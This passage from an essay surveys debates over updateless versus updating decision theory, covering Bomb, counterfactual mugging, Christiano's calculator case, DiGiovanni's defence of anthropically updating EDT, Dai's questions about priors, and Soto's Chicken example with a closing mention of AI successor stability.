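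Demski answered that the description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, and so includes the far more likely outcomes in which people who take Left find no bomb. He compared objecting to FDT's advice after seeing the bomb to complaining about an excellent bet because it happened to lose. On his view, anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and a theory does well if its policies have the highest expected utility by the resulting prior. MacAskill objected that this standard would absurdly tell an agent that expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but found by tasting that it preferred hummus, to choose avocado because of its prior. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example, but someone who rejects the prior as a standard can still reject it in Bomb.

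A commenter thought that a version of MacAskill's argument succeeded against UDT, at least for human beings. If the predictor simulated you seeing an empty Left box, then a bomb shows that the predictor made an error, and UDT also recommends Right. But if the simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. An egoist who cares only about whichever of the two she is will reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent her values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is her, so in effect it makes her care about her copies.

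Someone pointed out that she would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but she had made no such commitment, and the commenter didn't know what to say to her unless her values were somehow mistaken. Another suggestion was that she adopt UDT on seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen it and made no commitment. She would then take Right and follow UDT from that moment on. The commenter's only objection was that she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way. She might want to think for a long time before making such alien values permanent, and until then UDT would be incompatible with her existing values.

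## Defences of updating, 2021 to 2026

An altruist who rejects UDT can still be an EDT agent. She updates on what she has seen, including the fact that she exists, and then treats her choice as evidence of what people like her will choose. In the Incubator, this combination led her to pay up to 4/5 for the ticket, although the best policy by her own values was to pay at most 2/3. In 2021, Paul Christiano used a simpler case to argue that EDT agents should not update before they calculate expected utility.

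Someone gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50% and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator displays "true". She can now take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. A lone gambler who is 99% confident expects to lose $9.01, so she refuses. Christiano supposed instead that she is an altruist, and that the universe is so large that N copies of her face the same choice, each with her own calculator. The copies who see "true" all decide as she does. If the statement is true, there are 0.99N of them, and if it is false, there are only 0.01N. Having updated to 99%, she values the bet at

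0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 = 0.88N.

She accepts. She would even risk $9,800 to win $1, while the lone gambler would risk no more than $99.

She has used the calculator's display twice, once to raise her confidence that the statement is true and again to work out how many copies are betting with her in each case. If she keeps the original 50% and still counts the copies, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 = −4.5N, and the most she will risk is again $99. Christiano thought an EDT agent who cares about all the copies has to count them, so he gave up the update. In his view, "updating" describes part of what a good expected utility calculation does, so the agent shouldn't also do it beforehand.

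A commenter defended the double count by pointing to the copies it leaves out. Some copies see "false", and they might bet on "false" at the same stakes whenever she bets on "true". Then, whether or not the statement is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N, so an altruist who updates also refuses the bet. Her updating does harm only if her choice is linked to the copies who share her reading and not to the others.

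The charge also assumes that she cares about the copies. An egoist who counts only her own winnings gets the right answer by updating. If she kept the probability at 50% and counted only her own bet, she would be ignoring evidence from a reliable calculator.

### Updating as a change in whom one cares about

Christiano suggested that the rest of the dispute about updating is about values or identity, though he was less confident of this than of the calculator case. He described two copies, A and B, who live in separate but otherwise identical worlds and each have a button. If A presses hers, A loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. As long as neither knows which copy she is, each expects to gain 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = $0.50 by pressing, so both press.

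Then each sees her letter. A keeps her dollar if she now cares only about copies who have seen what she has seen, and presses if she still cares about B. So for egoists, Christiano treated updating as a change in whom the agent cares about. He thought this also explained why they would want to modify themselves. Any two agents can gain by promising to value each other's welfare, and two who start out identical can easily see what terms would be fair.

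He did not extend this to altruists. If both copies exist and both want as much happiness as possible, learning their letters gives them no reason to disagree. If only one of them exists, it feels strange for her to give up a real dollar, but Christiano attributed the strangeness to the word "exist". He asked in what sense A fails to exist if B gets money because of what A decides.

A commenter asked whether an agent would help a recent copy of itself, and whether it would help a version of itself that doesn't exist in the ordinary sense. The commenter thought it reasonable to say yes to both, and possible for a selfish agent to say no to both. Helping only the copies that exist, as an altruist who cares only about the actual world would, seemed to the commenter to be a confusion about existence. The altruist can reply that Omega can work out what a person would do even if that person doesn't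 exist, just as an engineer can work out how an unbuilt bridge would fall. Omega's prediction about her doesn't create patients in the heads world for her to help.

In an interview excerpted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano agreed with Robert Wiblin that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic, because the two sides use words such as "right" differently and are interested in different questions. But anyone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails must still decide whether to hand over the $100.

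### Two bets that lose together

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defended the combination Christiano had attacked. He accepted that an altruist who updates on her own existence and uses EDT will take bets that look bad, but denied that this gives her a reason to change her beliefs.

His main example was a pair of bets that the philosopher Rachael Briggs devised for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. On Sunday, before the toss, the researchers offer her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 14 = $1.50, so she takes it. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. How she values this bet depends on how likely she thinks tails is and on whether she counts one or both of the waking bets after tails.

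| Value of betting on waking | Counts one bet | Counts both bets after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Tails has probability 1/2 | −$6.50 | −$3.50 |
| Tails has probability 2/3 | −$2.33 | +$1.67 |

Beauty accepts only if she both updates to 2/3 and counts both bets. If the coin came up heads, she wins $17 and loses $19. If it came up tails, she loses $14 and wins $6 twice. Either way, she loses $2 overall. This is a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

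DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether she can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she will commit to taking the Sunday bet and refusing the others. Under EDT she should do so, because she has not woken up yet and has nothing to update on. An agent with his views will therefore not predictably lose money if it can make commitments. If she can't bind herself, she will wake up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads. The bet in front of her will then be worth $1.67 whatever she did on Sunday, and he sees no reason for her to refuse it.

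A Beauty who foresees this on Sunday can't protect herself by turning down the first bet. By her Sunday odds, she would still lose $3.50 on average on the waking bets, and she would give up the $1.50 she expects to win on the first. But she would pay up to $3.50 for a way to make herself refuse the waking bets.

DiGiovanni made the same distinction in counterfactual mugging, saying that someone who can commit before the coin toss should do so and pay, but someone "born into" the problem, who hears of it only after losing, should refuse.

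He considered the reply that a choice ought to be part of the policy that is best by some prior. He couldn't prove this wrong to anyone who held it as a basic principle. But he didn't see why an agent that no longer has the earlier point of view should decide as if it did, given that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He found maximising expected value by one's updated beliefs at least as compelling a starting point. He also noted that a Dutch book argument is much less interesting if it persuades only people who already accept the principle. Leong had reached the same conclusion about the claim that agents who pay Omega do better on average.

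### Beliefs that don't depend on values

DiGiovanni's other main argument was that if an agent should avoid the double count by not updating, its beliefs would have to depend on its decision theory and values. The double count arises only for an agent that uses EDT and cares about others in its position. Someone undecided between EDT and CDT would therefore have to adjust their estimate of how the coin landed to match their confidence in each theory, and an altruist who became more selfish would have to revise their estimate too. He could think of no other subject on which beliefs about the world should depend on values in this way.

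He also thought there were good reasons to update that have nothing to do with betting. Let w be a world and x an observation. If "I" refers to a point of view that could equally well have been that of any observer in w, then

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × the share of observers in w who observe x.

If she was certain to exist in any world suited to her, the first factor is 1, and the formula gives a version of SSA. If her chance of existing rises with the number of observers, the product is proportional to the number who observe x, and the formula gives SIA. A commenter complained that DiGiovanni had assumed what he needed. DiGiovanni had granted some merit to the rival view, that each of us is guaranteed to be the person she is, and then gone on without it. He had claimed only that his alternative was plausible, which is enough to show that updating isn't arbitrary but not that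 it is correct.

The same commenter compared EDT and SIA to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it last. Either recipe works, but nobody should follow both and add the red twice. DiGiovanni replied that the comparison assumes EDT and SIA share a goal. He said that SIA is a rule about what to believe and EDT is a rule about what to do, and that he wasn't trying to arrive at the policy that is best according to an earlier prior.

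He then argued that an EDT agent can also violate that standard without updating. Ten people close their eyes, and God tosses a coin. God puts a red jacket on one of them at random if the coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays, say, $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 for each person.

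Suppose you find yourself wearing a red jacket, and you follow a minimal rule that eliminates only worlds in which nobody has your evidence. Somebody has a red jacket in both worlds, so you still give tails a probability of 1/2. If you are an altruist who expects everyone to choose as you do, the deal is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2.50, and you refuse. An egoist values it at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = $2 and accepts. An altruist may also accept if she doubts that the others will follow her. If her accepting raises each of the other nine people's chance of accepting by c, the deal is worth $(2 − 4.5c) to her, which is positive when c is below about 0.44.

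Updating on the jacket raises the probability of tails to 10/11. The deal is then worth −$0.45 even to an egoist, so everyone refuses, and updating prevents the loss. The example doesn't count against UDT, though, because a UDT agent calculates the expected value of −$0.25 from the prior and refuses without needing any view about what the jacket shows.

A commenter on Christiano's post found a case that is harder for DiGiovanni. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money a charity gets, and it can cheaply create 1,000 copies of itself in whatever state of mind it likes. It considers a plan to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies that are in exactly its present state of mind. Under SIA, an agent with that plan is probably in the winning world, because that world contains 1,001 agents in this state of mind and the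 losing one contains only one:

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

Buying the ticket now seems to be worth $91 to the charity, compared with $10 from an ordinary donation, but the ticket's real average return is $1.

This agent's mistake is to treat a plan to make copies as evidence that it will win. It doesn't count the prize twice, since there is only one. DiGiovanni had left such cases out of his post because he thought they raised no new kind of difficulty. He thought they resembled older cases in which an EDT agent pays for good news it can't bring about, and he was prepared to accept EDT's verdicts in those cases. His advice to commit in advance may not help, because an earlier self could also plan to make copies of its own state of mind.

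### Each moment as a separate decider

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni based his position on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as different decision-makers who share most of their values but not their evidence. Two people can each choose rationally and still produce a result that is bad for both, and Hedden thought the same was true of one person at two times. A diachronic Dutch book shows that Sunday's Beauty and Monday's Beauty coordinate badly, but it doesn't show which of them made a mistake.

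The earlier self can still influence the later one, as one person can influence another. If she can really bind her later self, she should. DiGiovanni distinguished this from intending that the later self will pay. An intention to go to the gym usually works because the later self has some reason to go along with it, such as not wanting to waste the effort already made. He struggled to imagine feeling that way about giving up money he could see. He worried that people overestimate how firmly they have committed themselves, and give up money without getting the benefits that only a real commitment brings.

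Joe Carlsmith had asked why the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker should rig up a bomb to make herself pay in the city when she could just pay. DiGiovanni answered with a story about the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as her daughter does. The mother meets the traveller and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. Her daughter is already safe, so burning the money would achieve nothing. DiGiovanni thought the traveller is in the same position as her mother once she reaches the city.

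The comparison suits an altruist particularly well. Her earlier self also wanted people in the actual world to do well, so when she refuses after tails, she is acting on their shared goal with better information. An egoist whose concern has narrowed doesn't share a goal with his earlier self, who wanted money for the future winner when he no longer does.

But the story of the mother also shows what the view gives up. The driver rescues only travellers he expects to pay, whereas nobody's rescue depended on what their mother would burn. DiGiovanni has to hold that the dependence of rescue on payment matters to the traveller in the desert but no longer matters to her in the city.

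### Whose prior?

Wei Dai argued that an agent may expect its future self to act against its present wishes, but be unwilling to commit that self to particular actions because the future self will know more. The natural solution is to make the future self updateless and remove its indexical values. Any agent that can modify itself has this incentive, so most agents that ever make a decision will be updateless. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if almost no agents do it.

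DiGiovanni agreed that an agent should make itself updateless when it can, but only relative to the prior it has when it does so. According to the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, this holds for an EDT agent facing Omega only if the agent regards its choice as correlated with Omega's simulation. That assumption is questionable, though descriptions of the problem usually include it. Given the assumption, the agent commits itself for every future toss but has no obligation to pay on tosses whose results it already knows.

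Such an agent is updateless about events after it binds itself but not about earlier ones, so it loses money by waiting. If Omega tosses a coin every day and the agent waits ten days before binding itself, it gives up an expected 10 × $4,950 = $49,500, which it cannot recover later.

Ruth could freeze her values or rewind them, and an agent can likewise rewind its prior. Suppose Omega's terms have always been public knowledge. One coin came up tails before a woman was born, and she learned about it at primary school. Another came up tails last year, when she was thirty, and Omega will toss a third tomorrow. What she pays depends on the prior she uses.

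| Prior | Coin tossed before her birth | Last year's coin | Tomorrow's coin, if it comes up tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she has today | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| The one she had at fifteen | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| One that predates all her observations | Pays | Pays | Pays |

DiGiovanni's advice puts her in the top row. Dai asked what would stop her from moving down. She might be unsure today whether updatelessness is right, and resolve to adopt it, using today's prior, if she ever decides that it is. If she does decide that, she could reflect that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about the idea. She could then ask why she shouldn't act as if she had made it at fifteen, since it seems to be an accident that nobody told her about the idea then.

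DiGiovanni replied that there would be a mistake to correct only from the point of view of a predecessor, and that she isn't that predecessor. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have been able to settle their values permanently.

That question shows that it is unclear whom a backward commitment would honour. A real fifteen-year-old has a real prior, which may be a bad one. If she gave a probability above one in three to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, honouring her commitment would mean refusing every mugging since. An idealised fifteen-year-old, who understands decision theory and has sensible views about predictors, never existed, so nobody is let down if the commitment is broken. In the bottom row, there is no person to idealise. DiGiovanni objected to following UDT about logical facts on the same ground, since nobody ever floated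 in a void before finding out whether they would exist. Fallenstein's 2010 argument about the blue sky relied on the similar idea that no one had ever been in a position to want the commitment.

Dai argued that people's minds don't run a decision theory with a fixed utility function, so they can't settle the matter by asking what their theory recommends. For an agent whose mind did, the top row would be obvious. Since people are moved by philosophical arguments, they have to wait and see which arguments turn out to be good. Dai did not claim that the bottom row was correct. DiGiovanni accepted Dai's description of people and saw no conflict between it and his own view.

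Dai granted that updating might be correct for anyone with indexical values, and that updating agents might be scarce because few agents have such values, though we do. He then asked whether it is correct for us to have those values and, if so, why so few agents would keep them. DiGiovanni answered that most agents would lack those values because their earlier selves had bound them, whereas his had never bound him. He added that he didn't care about counterfactual worlds while the real one had problems to fix.

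His answer explains the numbers, because if every agent that can rewrite its successors does so, updateless successors will be common whether or not updating is a mistake, just as most people in a country may speak a language because their parents did. By the same reasoning, though, his escaping a rewrite doesn't show that his values are the right ones to have. Dai said he remained about where he had been in 2011, unsure whether to freeze selfish values or rewind them.

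Dai and DiGiovanni also disagreed about what the weights in a UDT calculation could mean. Dai thinks they can measure how much an agent cares about each world. DiGiovanni replied that when he forms a belief, he doesn't seem to ask himself how much he cares about different worlds.

### Cooperating with one's past self

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to make UDT's advice easier to accept by presenting it as a commitment rather than a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that agents sometimes do better by binding themselves in advance. The post proposes a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made it pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, even though she knows she would be richer if she walked away. She pays out of loyalty to her past self and doesn't need to believe that other worlds are real or that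 she is changing the past.

The post applies this to a version of Bomb in which the other box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A woman who has made the commitment sees the live bomb, weeps and reaches for the glitter, but finds that she can't take it. She takes the live bomb and burns to death. The author thought the story at least made it conceivable that a real person would choose this way, and left whether anyone could actually do it as an empirical question.

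According to the post, it is a tautology that one should make the great commitment. This is nearly true for future problems, but someone who makes the commitment today may already have lost a toss yesterday, and by her present beliefs she does better to exclude that toss. The argument therefore gives her reason to be updateless only about future problems. Any reason to include past ones has to come from the loyalty itself. Someone who feels that loyalty can pay for yesterday's toss without caring about the heads world at all, as McAllister's rule-follower could, but an altruist will weigh it against what the $100 could do for people who exist.

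The post also assumes that a person can bind herself to an action by resolving to take it, which DiGiovanni doubts. Its author compared the commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early, which often works. DiGiovanni would group that with the trip to the gym, as a case where the later self has little to lose.

Christopher Meacham had already proposed a similar idea in academic philosophy, cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act. In a LessWrong discussion of why it had attracted so little interest, one commenter suggested that UDT's advice looks bizarre to people because its utility function excludes indexical values, which people seem to have. Philosophers may take those values for granted.

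### Learning and commitment

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in February 2024 that being updateless has a drawback whatever the agent values. He described seeing the coin as not so different from a change in the utility function, since the agent used to maximise over two worlds and now maximises over one. This is how updating causes trouble, but an agent that never lets its choices depend on what it learns is stuck with the mistakes in its prior, as in Demski's Lizard World.

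Soto's main example was the game of Chicken, in which two players each either stand firm or give way. Suppose a player gets 4 if she stands firm and the other gives way, 0 if it is the other way round, and 2 if both give way. If both stand firm, each loses 10. A player who waits to see what her opponent does will give way to one who stands firm. An opponent who knows this will stand firm, and she will get 0. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the opponent would give way to someone already committed, then committing now is worth

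0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

She commits before she can learn anything that would weaken her position. If the opponent has the same prior and reasons the same way, they both lose 10. Each wanted to move first, which meant deciding while knowing as little as possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents afraid to learn. He argued that an updateless agent can look at everything and respond to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted, so learning never damages its coordination with that self. In his view, an agent should need to stay ignorant only if somebody else goes out of their way to punish it for knowing.

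Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated for a general audience. He restated the trade-off as a choice about which future actions should depend on which information. A player can avoid a collision by making her action depend on what her opponent does, but the opponent may then exploit her. Making her action independent of the opponent's prevents that exploitation but risks a collision. No rule settles this choice for every prior, and she has to make it before she knows which option will turn out well. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the worry about ignorance but not this problem, because two agents with different priors can each follow the best policy given their own prior and still collide.

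The players' values matter more here than Soto's general statement suggests. Two altruists who both want the highest total have no reason to race in this game. The total is −20 if both stand firm and 4 otherwise, and neither cares who gets the 4. The race is a problem for egoists, and for altruists who disagree about what is good.

Soto was arguing against a slogan that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict because they will all be updateless. A further question is whether an updateless agent would stay updateless. Demski had pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved it would, and Demski and colleagues took up the problem in March 2025. Earlier researchers had studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Because of Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can prove its own proofs trustworthy, such an agent has difficulty approving a successor that reasons just as it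 does. Stuart Armstrong noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that they would preserve their design. Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.
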